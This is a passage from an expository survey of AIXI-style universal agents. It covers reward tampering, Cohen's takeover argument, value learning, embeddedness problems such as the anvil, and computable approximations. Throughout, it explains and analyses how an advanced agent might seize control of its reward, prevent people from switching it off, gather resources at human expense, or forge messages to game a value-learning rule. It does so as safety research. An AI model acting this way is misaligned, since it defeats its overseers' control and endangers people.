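Assumption 3 is that the agent has no large bias against the proximal hypothesis. Cohen thinks this fails for an agent that has only played chess, because "I get a reward for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. But an agent that does useful work in the world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds few extra bits to that model.

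**Assumption 4** is that testing the two hypotheses is cheap. How cheap it has to be depends on the bias and on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the robot's distal hypothesis is that it gets a reward when its owner is satisfied, and its proximal hypothesis, k bits longer, is that it gets one when the button goes down. Cleaning earns an average of 0.7 per minute under both. The robot can test them by spending one minute pressing the button itself. If the proximal hypothesis is right, it can then collect 1 per minute for as long as it likes. Without discounting, the test is worthwhile if the number of minutes left exceeds

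(7/3) · 2ᵏ.

| Extra bits in the proximal hypothesis | Time left that makes the test worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 4 | More than 37 minutes |
| 20 | About 4.7 years |
| 30 | About 4,800 years |

A robot that only counts reward from the next five minutes wouldn't run the test in any of these cases. Cohen therefore considers short-sighted agents, which he calls myopic, a promising way to avoid the problem, but he doubts that developers will settle for them because many useful tasks require long-term planning.

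**Assumption 5** is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably gain control of its reward, unless we have theoretical grounds to rule this out. Cohen has designed an exception, in which the agent and a human operator stay sealed in a room for as long as the agent's rewards count. **Assumption 6** is that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

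The last two assumptions make tampering catastrophic. An agent that already receives the maximum reward can still increase its expected reward by making interruptions less likely, for example by cutting the chance of losing the signal from one in a million to one in ten million. It can always use more energy and materials to guard the camera, and people need some of that energy to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

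### Objections to the intervention argument

The interviewers on Hear This Idea ask why the agent wouldn't just change the number in its own memory, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replies that people would notice and switch it off, so to collect the maximum reward for a long time, it must also stop them from doing that. He doesn't expect weaker agents to tamper openly, because they would expect to lose later rewards. The absence of tampering in weak agents is therefore poor evidence that strong ones won't tamper.

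They also suggest holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. But the designers need a signal for this, such as a second button, and the proximal hypothesis can then become "the number the camera reads, unless someone is pressing the second button", which again fits all the observations. Cohen thinks enough of these complications might make the proximal hypothesis so long that the agent ignores it, and he would like someone to study this. For AIXI, we could try to choose a reference machine that penalises proximal programs, but we would first have to recognise them among arbitrary programs. There are also many of them, since the reward passes through a camera, a wire and a memory cell.

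Another objection is that an agent may know how to take control of its reward and still decline. A commenter on *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* compares such an agent to a monk who believes narcotics would feel better than any meditation but refuses them because they would replace his current goals. The comparison fits an agent with goals other than reward. AIXI has no such goals for tampering to replace, so the comparison doesn't apply to it.

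Cohen deliberately chose probabilities that lean towards optimism. Among very advanced agents whose developers take no special care, he allows a 40% chance that assumption 2 fails for at least 40% of them, and a 25% chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35%. But he gives only a 10% chance that every such agent breaks at least one assumption, and a single agent that breaks none could be enough for catastrophe. Counting all the routes to safety, including laws that stop people building these agents, he gets at most a 61% chance of survival. The argument that the assumptions lead to tampering is fairly tight, but the estimates of how often real systems will meet them depend on judgement and have much less support.

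### Do trained models seek reward?

The argument also assumes that an advanced system tries to get reward. Cohen's interviewers raised an objection from the AI researcher Alex Turner, who argues that trained systems do not aim at reward. In common training methods, a reward changes the model's parameters to make the preceding behaviour more likely, and the model may never represent the reward. This is like breeding from the best-performing dog in each litter without ever giving a dog a treat.

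Cohen replies that an agent that masters a new video game within fifty rounds must treat the score as evidence about what to do and then try to raise it. The argument doesn't depend on whether we call this "wanting reward." He concedes that a system trained on one narrow task can do well without such reasoning.

Turner's objection doesn't apply to AIXI itself, because AIXI's formula maximises expected reward from the first step, without any training. The objection concerns whether the argument about AIXI also applies to trained systems.

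### Keeping the reward but limiting the agent

Besides myopia, Cohen and colleagues discuss imitating people, quantilisation (choosing at random among the better actions that a person might take), risk aversion, and inferring goals from human behaviour. They have concerns about each.

Developers already train a model to imitate people, then train it for reward with a penalty for straying too far from the original imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent if the imitator is a Bayesian predictor. In an unfamiliar situation, such a predictor assigns some probability to a person doing something strange, so the agent can do it with little penalty. They also trained a language model in this way and found signs that the problem could matter in practice. They propose instead forbidding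 anything a trusted person might not do, which is much stricter.

### Learning which goal is right

Other proposals replace the reward. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) describes an agent with a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores whole histories, and a rule that gives each function a probability depending on the history. The agent values a possible future by averaging the functions' scores for it, weighted by the probabilities the functions would have if that future came about.

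The post *Value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich. The drone should deliver it to your office if you are at work and to your home otherwise, so it should change its utility function when it learns where you are.

The rule for changing probabilities now takes the place of the reward, and the agent may try to exploit that rule. In the carpet example, at odds of eight to one that the owner cares about looks and not dust, quick passes were worth 0.89 per minute. An honest answer from the owner raised this to about 0.94, not counting the time it took to ask. But if the rule accepts any message from the owner's phone as the owner's answer, the robot can send itself the message "only looks matter" and expect a full 1 per minute. If the rule ignores messages that the robot wrote itself, the forgery leaves the odds unchanged, and asking the owner is better.

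Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when agents of this kind have an incentive to influence what they learn, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that has no such incentive. Unless an agent is built this way, its designers need an updating rule that it can't find a way to manipulate.

### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard wanted a utility function that refers to the world itself. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent looks for the single program that best explains its history, balancing fit against length. It then estimates the program's hidden states and scores them. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. When they are out of sight, he cares how they are and judges this from his model of the house, so looking at a photograph of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him.

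He tests the idea in a world of three bits that cycle through seven states, with a 1% chance of a glitch at each step. The agent sees two of the bits and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own sensors, which amounts to a delusion box. With working sensors, the agent can infer the third bit exactly from what it saw one step earlier. If it overwrites them, glitches accumulate without its knowledge. After a hundred blind steps, it would guess right only about 66% of the time, so it leaves its sensors alone.

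This protection depends on the glitches. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it gains nothing from accurate sensors. He also shows the result only for examples, not in general. The agent also needs an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He regards this as a much simpler kind of failure than wireheading, in which an agent takes over its own reward.

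The designers of Hibbard's agent can't point to a state in its model, because the agent hasn't learned the model yet. They have to describe what they want, for example "John Smith is healthy", and let the agent find a matching structure. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard's agent also uses only the best program, so it loses the uncertainty that AIXI retains. In the carpet example, it would adopt the program with a weight of 8/9 and ignore the other.

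### Scoring every program

In 2012, Alex Mennen proposed a version of AIXI that keeps the whole mixture. Its utility function U scores a pair: a program q and the agent's sequence of actions. Together these determine everything that happens inside the program, including events that the agent never observes. The agent chooses its actions to maximise

Σ 2^(−|q|) · U(q, a₁a₂a₃…), summed over the programs q that would have printed the percepts so far.

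Mennen's agent uses percepts only as evidence about which program is running. Suppose U measures the dust on the floor inside each program. If the robot tapes a picture of a clean floor over its sensor, it will see "clear" forever, but the programs still contain the dust, so the score doesn't improve. The agent therefore gains nothing from a delusion box, as long as U measures the right thing.

U is difficult to write because AIXI's programs include ones that describe worlds made of floor tiles, particles and things nobody has thought of. Mennen's formula assumes that someone has already decided what counts as dust in all of them. It avoids the ontological crisis from the last section by requiring the designers to resolve every possible crisis in advance.

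The true world may also be missing from the mixture. If the world contains computers as powerful as the agent, the agent can only consider approximations to it. The approximations that survive are those that predict percepts well, but they may still be wrong about the dust.

We can turn Mennen's utility into a function of histories by averaging the scores of the programs that fit each history, using their current weights. Suppose the sensor has shown "clear" for an hour. If the programs with a clean floor have 90% of the weight, and the rest have a dirty floor and a broken sensor, the history scores 0.9. If the history also shows that the robot taped over its sensor an hour ago, most of the weight will be on programs with a dirty floor, and the same percepts might score 0.2. An agent that maximises this average makes the same choices as Mennen's. So a utility function over histories can penalise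 tampering, because histories include actions. But the designers still had to score the programs to calculate it. The average also involves dividing by the total weight of the programs that fit, so we generally can't approximate it steadily from below, even if we could do that for U.

### AIXI with any continuous utility function

Wyeth and Hutter give the general theory for utilities over histories. They move beyond reward for two reasons. Maximizing reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power no matter who administers the rewards, and designers may want a modular utility function that they can specify and replace. Their agent can have any non-negative, continuous utility function. The one in the waiting example was not continuous.

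Continuity excludes goals whose value can't be estimated closely from any finite history. It allows "Spend as many of the first thousand minutes as possible with a clear reading" but excludes "From some minute onwards, never see dust again", because whatever the readings so far, the next one could show dust, or a permanent clean period could start tomorrow.

If histories can end, this agent also needs a value for the ones that end. Its designers can assign that value directly or use the worst case, as with the Choquet value.

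Wyeth and Hutter's theorem doesn't determine which of these functions to use. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, for example, fits the theory and still uses the delusion box. Wyeth and Hutter say that their framework includes the earlier proposals by Hibbard and Mennen. Converting a utility over programs into a utility over histories requires an average like the one above, and the result must be continuous.

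The proposals differ in what they score and in how much they leave to the designers:

| Proposal | What the utility scores | Does it cover every situation? | What the designers must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The reward in each percept | Yes, while percepts arrive | A process that sends rewards |
| Dewey | Histories, under several candidate functions | Yes, if each candidate and the updating rule do | The candidates and the rule |
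| Hibbard | Hidden states of one learned model | No, the description may match nothing | A description of what to look for |
| Mennen | Programs together with actions | Only if U has a value for every program | A score for every computable world |
| Wyeth and Hutter | Histories, including ones that end | Yes | A continuous function of histories |

### Gliders in an unknown world

Yudkowsky posed the underlying problem in a much simpler universe, the Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is live or dead, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. The task is to specify an agent with unlimited computing power that tries to make gliders. The agent must be free to model its world in any way that predicts well, so the designers can't build in the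 assumption that the world is a grid.

If designers who want an agent to make gliders in the Game of Life could fix the program it uses to model the world, they would only have to count the gliders in that program. Otherwise, the agent might consider one program that updates the grid cell by cell, another that stores large blocks and skips many steps at a time, and a third that treats each glider as a particle with a position and a direction. All three can produce the same percepts. A search for the glider's five-cell pattern works in the first program, misses gliders that form and vanish during the skipped steps of the second, and finds nothing in the third.

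The designers could make Mennen's U score every program by giving 0 to any program in which the search finds nothing. But suppose only two programs fit the percepts, and the particle program is four bits shorter than the cell-by-cell one. The particle program has 16/17 of the weight, but its score is 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent will choose its actions using only the cell-by-cell program, which has the remaining 1/17. This works if the two programs agree about the effects of those actions. If only the particle program is right about them, the agent will pursue gliders that its actions never produce. Yudkowsky described the challenge as unsolved.

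## What changes when the agent is part of its environment

An agent that lived in the Game of Life would itself be a pattern of live and dead cells. A stray glider could hit the cells that hold its memory or compute its next move. AIXI doesn't face this risk, because Hutter's model puts its calculations on a work tape that the environment can't touch. Its history always contains the percepts that arrived and the actions it chose, and its formula assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. The cleaning robot's processor, however, is part of its environment, since it is a chip in a plastic case that rolls around the flat.

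### Damage to the sensor, the memory and the choice

Suppose a falling book cuts the wire that carries percepts to the processor. The processor still reads a voltage at its input. If the cut wire reads as zeros and three zeros stand for "clear, reward 0", the robot receives that percept every minute. If the wire reads as ones and the designers gave that code a reward of 1, the robot receives the maximum reward from then on. The reward is defined in both cases, and AIXI can learn to predict it, because a flat in which the percepts freeze after a book falls is a computable environment. A flat in which crossed wires make the wheels turn left when the robot chooses right is also computable.

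Damage to the memory is harder to represent. For the agent with two levers, L always gives 0.6, and R either always gives 0 (probability 2/3) or always gives 1 (probability 1/3). With four steps left, AIXI's formula values trying R at 2.53 and pulling L throughout at 2.40. Suppose that pulling R also resets the agent's memory to what it was before the pull, while a separate clock keeps counting steps. The agent gets 1/3 on average from R, forgets the result and has three steps left with its old beliefs. If it pulls L for those three steps, its total is 0.33 + 1.80 = 2.13, so it should have pulled L from the start. The formula still gives 2.53 because every later choice in it depends on the complete history. An environment can only produce the next percept, so no hypothesis in the mixture can represent the reset.

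A fault in the decision procedure has a similar effect. Suppose L gives 0.6, Z gives 0, and S gives 1 the first time and 0 after that. Pulling S also sends a surge through the processor that makes the agent choose the worst action from then on. With ten steps left, AIXI values pulling S once and then L nine times at 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, and pulling L ten times at 6. It pulls S and gets 1, then pulls Z nine times and gets 0 each time. It already knew that Z gives 0, so these pulls give it no evidence that its forecast for L was wrong.

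### The anvil

In March 2014, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI, argued that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction. In his example, which draws on Yudkowsky, people reward AIXI for scientific discoveries and let it design its own experiments. AIXI then drops an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since AIXI's mixture contains programs that stop printing. Bensinger's better argument is that a program which prints the history so far and then stops when the anvil lands needs extra bits for the stopping rule, and nothing in the agent's experience favours that rule. In his follow-up dialogue, *The Problem with AIXI*, he compares the agent to someone who keeps getting burned in strange ways while making toast, and asks what probability that person should give to the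 universe ending at the next attempt.

The dialogue also considers possible repairs. The engineers could lower the reward whenever AIXI lifts an anvil, but AIXI would then learn which dangers the engineers notice, and might test what happens when nobody is near the button. They could add a special output symbol for death, but programs that print a symbol AIXI has never seen are again longer than programs that don't. Bensinger concedes that after a series such as 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff predictor may well expect 2 and then endless zeros, but he doubts that a robot's experience just before a fatal accident would follow such a simple pattern.

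An anonymous AIXI specialist replied that there is no real difference between receiving no more observations and receiving "black" forever with a fixed reward, perhaps the worst possible, and that AIXI considers both. The specialist added that AIXI may not know anvils are dangerous before it drops one, but neither does any other learner, and people don't fully understand how they work either. The equivalence between missing percepts and a permanent state with reward 0 supports the first claim, but it doesn't determine how much weight the "black" programs have before the anvil falls.

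That weight affects the decision to drop the anvil less than Bensinger's example suggests. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.7 per minute for cleaning. Some programs predict that nothing changes after the anvil lands, some predict "black" with reward 0, and some predict a reward of 1 forever. The programs in which nothing changes give the same value whether or not the robot drops the anvil, so their weight doesn't affect which choice is better. Dropping it gives a higher expected reward only if the programs that predict 1 have more than 7/3 times the weight of those that predict "black".

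Carelessness is the more likely problem. Suppose the "black" programs have a weight of 2⁻²⁰, almost all the rest predict no change, and the robot has a year left. Rolling under a shelf that is certain to fall saves one minute of cleaning, worth 0.7 in reward. The robot calculates an expected loss of 2⁻²⁰ × 0.7 × 525,600, or about 0.35, which is less than the 0.7 it expects to gain, so it takes the shortcut.

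### Winning by changing one's own program

Nate Soares, also at MIRI, looked for cases in which an embodied agent fails without being destroyed. He used AIXItl, a version of AIXI that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time.

In his Precommitment game, one robot, Rob, carries cargo worth $1 and another, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega will drop its cargo for Rob only if it reads the first eight registers of Rob's computer and finds a very simple program there that is bound to drop the $1 in return. A short hard-coded program wins easily, but AIXItl controls only Rob's output register. The other registers hold AIXItl itself, so it can never put the simple program there, even if it replays the game forever.

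In the HeatingUp game, Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. Rob must do a lot of computation to find out how to exploit. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, each gets 1. Omega doesn't need to read Rob's code, because it measures his temperature and defects if he has been thinking hard. When AIXItl plays as Rob, it runs through a vast number of programs at every step and can't stop, so Omega defects and AIXItl gets 1.

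One reader objected that people can't stop their brains from giving off heat either. Soares answered that an ideal agent should still be able to win. Another reader pointed out that if Rob always runs hot, Omega can't infer his plans from his temperature. Given the payoffs, Omega then does better by cooperating as long as Rob exploits less than half the time. AIXItl therefore loses to an Omega that always punishes heat, but not necessarily to one that maximises its own payoff.

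Both games provide a legal reward at every step. AIXItl misses the higher rewards because they depend on its registers or its heat, which are not among its actions. Several readers suggested connecting its output to its own program. Soares replied that the result would no longer be AIXItl after the first step, and that the proofs about AIXItl would not cover it.

### What the robot would have chosen

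Hutter has long maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil. He argues that people believed in immaterial souls for most of history and mostly got along fine. Wyeth disagreed until they discovered they had been using different definitions of what AIXI does after a history containing actions it would not have chosen.

Under the usual definition, AIXI accepts the recorded actions and continues as well as it can. Wyeth compares this version of AIXI to someone who has watched a clumsy friend play a video game and then takes the controller. The friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game. Under the other definition, AIXI ignores the recorded actions, recalculates what it would have chosen after each percept, and treats those choices as its past.

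In the lever example, suppose engineers send a small surge through the processor that spoils a single choice, so the agent pulls Z and gets 0. The usual AIXI records that Z gives 0. The recalculating version works out that it would have chosen L, so it records that choosing L just after a surge gave 0. After a few such trials, it gives more weight to programs in which surges spoil its choices. If it also knows that S causes a permanent surge, it values S at 1 instead of 6.4.

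Wyeth proved that this version, with a corrupted processor, produces each series of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI in an environment whose rules include the corruption, so the two earn the same expected reward. The theorem assumes that the record of percepts is intact and that the agent recalculates its past choices exactly. Wyeth also argues informally that harmless tampering would teach the agent to avoid anvils. This argument assumes that the physics of large faults can be inferred simply from the physics of small ones.

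### Predicting actions and percepts together

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a more direct way to put the agent into the world. Its "joint AIXI" applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program had produced both. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but nobody had proved it.

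With this change, the agent treats its own actions as evidence about which world it is in. Suppose two programs have equal weight. In the first, the robot vacuums with probability 0.9 and vacuuming gives a reward of 1. In the second, it vacuums with probability 0.1 and vacuuming gives a reward of 0. Ordinary AIXI assigns no probabilities to its own actions, so it expects a reward of 0.5 from vacuuming. Joint AIXI expects 0.9, because if it vacuums, it is probably in the world the first program describes. Judging an action by what it would reveal about the world is called evidential decision theory.

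Joint AIXI's decision rule chooses its actions, and its mixture may not contain a program that generates them, so Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their simple test environment, the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They show that for some endless series of actions, the joint mixture never comes to reliably assign a high probability to the reward matching the action. This is the earlier problem of sequences in which every bit appears twice, with the action as the first bit of each pair and the reward as the second. Ordinary AIXI learns this environment whatever the actions are, because the rule "reward equals action" is one of its hypotheses.

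Solomonoff's normalisation solves part of this problem. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised joint mixture eventually predicts the percepts of every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, no matter who picks the actions, as long as the percepts never stop. Whether this also holds for stochastic environments is an open question.

These theorems are about prediction when actions are chosen to make it fail. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions, and Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. The theorems don't cover the anvil problem, memory damage or self-modification.

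### Why AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses

No program can calculate AIXI's actions. If one could, we could write an environment that runs this program and gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 whenever it does anything else. This environment would be computable, so it would be in the mixture with some weight w. AIXI would earn no reward there and, as in Orseau's proof, would come to expect none. But a policy of always doing something else would still have an expected value of at least w, so AIXI would switch to it, which is a contradiction.

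No program can calculate AIXI's actions. If two AIXI robots share a flat, neither has an exact model of the flat among its hypotheses, because those hypotheses are all programs and the flat contains the other robot.

Game theorists know a more general version of this difficulty. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer showed that players who learn by Bayes' rule come to predict each other in a repeated game if each gives some positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a "grain of truth". It is hard to meet because adding Anna's best strategy to the list that Ben considers changes Ben's beliefs, and his own best strategy may change as a result. If we then add Ben's new strategy to Anna's list, her best strategy may change, and so on. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

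Reflective oracles solve it by allowing some answers to be random. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* illustrates this with a "liar" program, which queries the oracle on whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half and then prints the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes, the program never prints 1, and if it answers no, the program always does, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

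Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that a machine with access to such an oracle can calculate the best policy for a mixture over all machines that use the same oracle. Such an agent can therefore include equally powerful agents among its hypotheses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the earlier paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies the missing proof. In a known repeated game, its Bayesian players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. Players who use Thompson sampling converge to one even when they don't know the game. Some of these strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program's estimates of them eventually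 settle on the right values.

An oracle also helps with joint prediction. Kusum's 2026 predictor, which limits the total error on doubled bits, would learn that the reward equals the action, whatever the actions are.

When a program stops producing output, the oracle fills in the missing bits and may choose them arbitrarily. Every hypothesis then gives a reward at every step, so the reward is always defined. But if a program stops producing output when the anvil lands, the oracle may continue it with a reward of 1 forever. The oracle also leaves no missing probability for the agent to interpret as its chance of dying.

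### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a different oracle that avoids this. It answers questions only about the forecasts of one universal mixture, whose programs may also query the oracle, and it leaves out the probability of silence. However, all agents must share one prior, and each can query the oracle only a limited number of times per action. The agents therefore plan a finite number of steps ahead, using an approximation that can improve over time.

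As in joint AIXI, each hypothesis generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. A program can therefore stop producing output when the agent's next action is due. According to the paper, this can be interpreted as the universe, including the agent, ceasing to exist. Ordinary AIXI can expect its percepts to stop, but none of its hypotheses describes the process that chooses its actions.

An agent like this can also treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice, even though defecting is the dominant strategy in standard game theory.

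A grain of truth still doesn't guarantee good choices. The paper constructs a reference machine based on Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. With this machine, an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead never converges to the best response to its own beliefs. This refutes a conjecture about Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts its own actions and plans one step ahead. Agents that plan further and further ahead do converge to a kind of equilibrium, but only relative to their own beliefs, which may be wrong about actions they never try.

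Predicting its own actions could help an agent with the lever that resets its memory. If it plans one step ahead and forecasts its later choices, it could predict that it will forget the result of R, and so value R at 2.13 and pull L. To learn that it forgets, it would need percepts from a log outside its own memory. The theorems don't cover that case, because they assume that the agent's record of its actions and percepts is correct.

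## What computable agents keep and lose

No program can calculate AIXI's choices, so anyone building an agent on this model has to replace the universal mixture, the exhaustive planning or both. The reward usually stays defined because it is still part of the percept, but the values the agent calculates from it can go wrong in new ways.

### How far out of reach AIXI is

A program can approximate M(x) from below, with estimates that only rise. A forecast M(xa)/M(x) is harder to approximate because its estimate is a ratio of two such estimates, and the ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the approximating program is applied to the toy machine with four programs and first finds the one that prints 010101…. It then estimates the chance of another 0 after the first 0 as zero. When it finds the program that prints 000000…, the estimate rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. When it finds the program that prints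 a single 0, the estimate falls to 4/7, which is correct.

The estimates still settle on the right value eventually, so the forecasts are limit-computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* compares the program to an anytime algorithm. We can stop it whenever we like, and its answer will be close to the truth if it has run long enough, but we don't know how long that is. Anything harder requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program will ever stop.

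| Quantity | How a program can approach it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| M(x) | From below | Σ₁ |
| Forecasts M(xa)/M(x) | In the limit | Δ₂ |
| Normalised M and its forecasts | In the limit | Δ₂ |
| Forecasts of the measure mixture | In the limit, with a halting oracle | Δ₃ |
| AIXI's best action, recursive value | In the limit, with a halting oracle | Δ₃ |
| A nearly best action, recursive value | In the limit | Δ₂ |
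| AIXI's best action, iterative value | In the limit, with a stronger oracle | Δ₄ |
| A nearly best action, iterative value | In the limit, with a halting oracle | Δ₃ |

The last column gives each row's level in the arithmetical hierarchy, the standard scale for degrees of incomputability. The levels for AIXI are upper bounds for an agent that discounts its rewards and has no last step.

Finding an exactly best action is harder than finding a nearly best one because actions can tie. If levers L and R are both worth exactly 0.6, a program's estimates might be 0.599 and 0.601, then 0.6002 and 0.5999, and so on. A program that always picks the lever with the higher estimate may switch forever. If it switches only when the other lever's estimate is more than 0.01 higher, it eventually settles, and its final choice is at most 0.01 worse than the best. This margin can shrink towards zero over time,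 at any computable rate.

If the agent knows its environment, and the environment is computable and never stops sending percepts, a program can calculate a nearly optimal policy by ignoring all rewards beyond some distant step. With the discount 0.99ᵗ and a tolerance of 1%, the cleaning robot would have to look 528 steps ahead. There are 24 combinations of action and percept at each step, so there are about 10⁷²⁹ possible histories.

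*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* adds a limit-computable version of BayesExp, the agent that explores whenever it could learn enough. This version's average shortfall still goes to zero. Both papers argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit-computable to be a useful guide to practice. This is a weak requirement for a robot that has to act once a minute, because nobody can tell it when the result of its calculation has stopped changing.

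### AIXItl

AIXItl, the agent in Soares's games, is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. It considers every policy program of at most l bits that needs at most t steps of computation per cycle. Each program must output an action and an estimate of its future reward.

In each cycle, AIXItl runs a set of programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate of its own future reward. A program with an inflated estimate could therefore be chosen over better ones. To prevent this, AIXItl first checks every possible proof of up to l_P bits and admits only the programs it can prove never give an estimate above their expected reward under the universal mixture ξ.

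According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, the proof search runs once and takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, and each cycle takes on the order of 2ˡ · t steps. If the programs have up to 100 bits and run for a million steps each, one cycle takes about 10³⁶ steps, or about 40 billion years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. The proof search takes even longer, because l_P is typically much larger than l.

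AIXItl still has a number to maximise after every history. If rewards are never negative, a program that always estimates its reward as 0 cannot overestimate it, so at least one program should qualify. But the number is now the reward that a program can be proved to earn. Suppose one program would earn 0.8 per minute by cleaning the whole flat, but no short proof guarantees it more than 0.1. If another program cleans only the hallway and a short proof guarantees it 0.2, AIXItl will clean only the hallway.

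Hutter acknowledges this limitation, though he doubts that sophisticated programs can produce good actions without some process of justification. He also notes that a program must be able to continue what another program began, which may be as hard as taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

His example of an encrypted message shows what the time limit changes. A short program can decrypt the message by searching for the prime factors of the public key. AIXI penalises programs for their length but not for their running time, so it has almost nothing to learn. AIXItl could find the factors if its proof search ran long enough, but no practical amount of time would suffice.

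### Monte Carlo AIXI

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) built the first version of AIXI that a real computer could run. They replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees. A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits of the history, and can look further back in some situations than in others. The context tree weighting algorithm combines the predictions of all trees up to a chosen depth without handling each tree separately.

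For planning, they replaced AIXI's exhaustive calculation with a tree search that samples possible futures. Each round of the search has four phases:

1. Starting from the present, follow the actions that look promising or that the search has rarely tried, until the path leaves the part of the tree built so far.
2. Add a new node to the tree there.
3. Play on to a fixed horizon with a simple policy, drawing each percept from the model.
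4. Use the total reward to update the estimates along the whole path.

The agent repeats this until its time runs out, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The model updates on simulated percepts as it would on real ones, so the search can find actions worth taking for the information they provide, as with the two levers.

Veness and colleagues reported encouraging results on various problems with random outcomes and hidden information. In 2026, *From AGI to ASI* still cited this agent as one of the more sophisticated approximations to AIXI.

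The prediction guarantee for computable agents depends on their model class. For every model ρ in the class, the total squared error is at most −ln w_ρ plus the relative entropy of the true environment with respect to ρ. If no model in the class is close to the truth, this bound can grow without limit. Suppose the owner presses the button every hundredth minute, whatever the robot does. Each minute adds five bits to the history, two for the action and three for the percept, so a tree that looks back 40 bits covers only the last eight minutes. It will give a press a probability of about 1% for most of each cycle and predict none of the presses. AIXI would learn the rule, because a short program can count to a hundred.

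Small model classes can also assign zero probability to the actual history, which leaves the agent without a forecast. Context tree weighting avoids this because it always gives both possible next bits a positive probability. After n zeros and no ones in some context, its basic estimate of the probability of a one is 1/(2n + 2).

A mixture of short programs can assign probability zero to series of percepts that the robot could receive. Suppose we keep only the programs of at most 20 bits, and each prints one fixed series of percepts. There are about two million of these programs, but the robot can receive about 60 million different series in ten minutes, so more than 96% of those series have probability zero.

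After such a history, the designers have to make up a forecast. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, allows any convention here and in one construction makes all percepts equally likely. Three of the robot's six percepts carry a reward of 1, so under that convention it would expect 0.5 per minute from every action. Its values are defined again, but they don't depend on anything it has experienced.

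### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans its entire future from scratch at every step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an alternative agent, Self-AIXI, which uses a second mixture, over policies, to predict its own actions from its past ones. Self-AIXI evaluates each action by assuming that this second mixture will choose all later actions, so it maximises over only one step.

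Suppose the agent faces the two levers again, with four steps left. L gives 0.6. There is a 1/3 probability that R gives 1 on every pull, and otherwise it gives 0 on every pull. Suppose also that Self-AIXI has two equally likely hypotheses about itself. In one, it always pulls L. In the other, it pulls L unless R has already given it a 1, in which case it stays with R.

| First action | Value if it always returns to L | Value if it stays with a good R | Average |
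|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| R | 2.13 | 2.53 | 2.33 |

AIXI would try R, but Self-AIXI pulls L. Both hypotheses predicted that action, so their weights stay the same. Self-AIXI would have tried R if it had been more than two-thirds sure that it would use the result.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's if its beliefs about actions it doesn't take meet a certain condition. They conjecture that this condition holds outside some exotic cases. Under the variant of the dogmatic prior from the last section, planning a fixed number of steps ahead can fail permanently.

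In experiments comparing approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI, both used a context-tree predictor and a tree search. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two. Self-AIXI's reward is defined in the same way as AIXI's, and exact Self-AIXI is also incomputable.

### Networks trained on random programs

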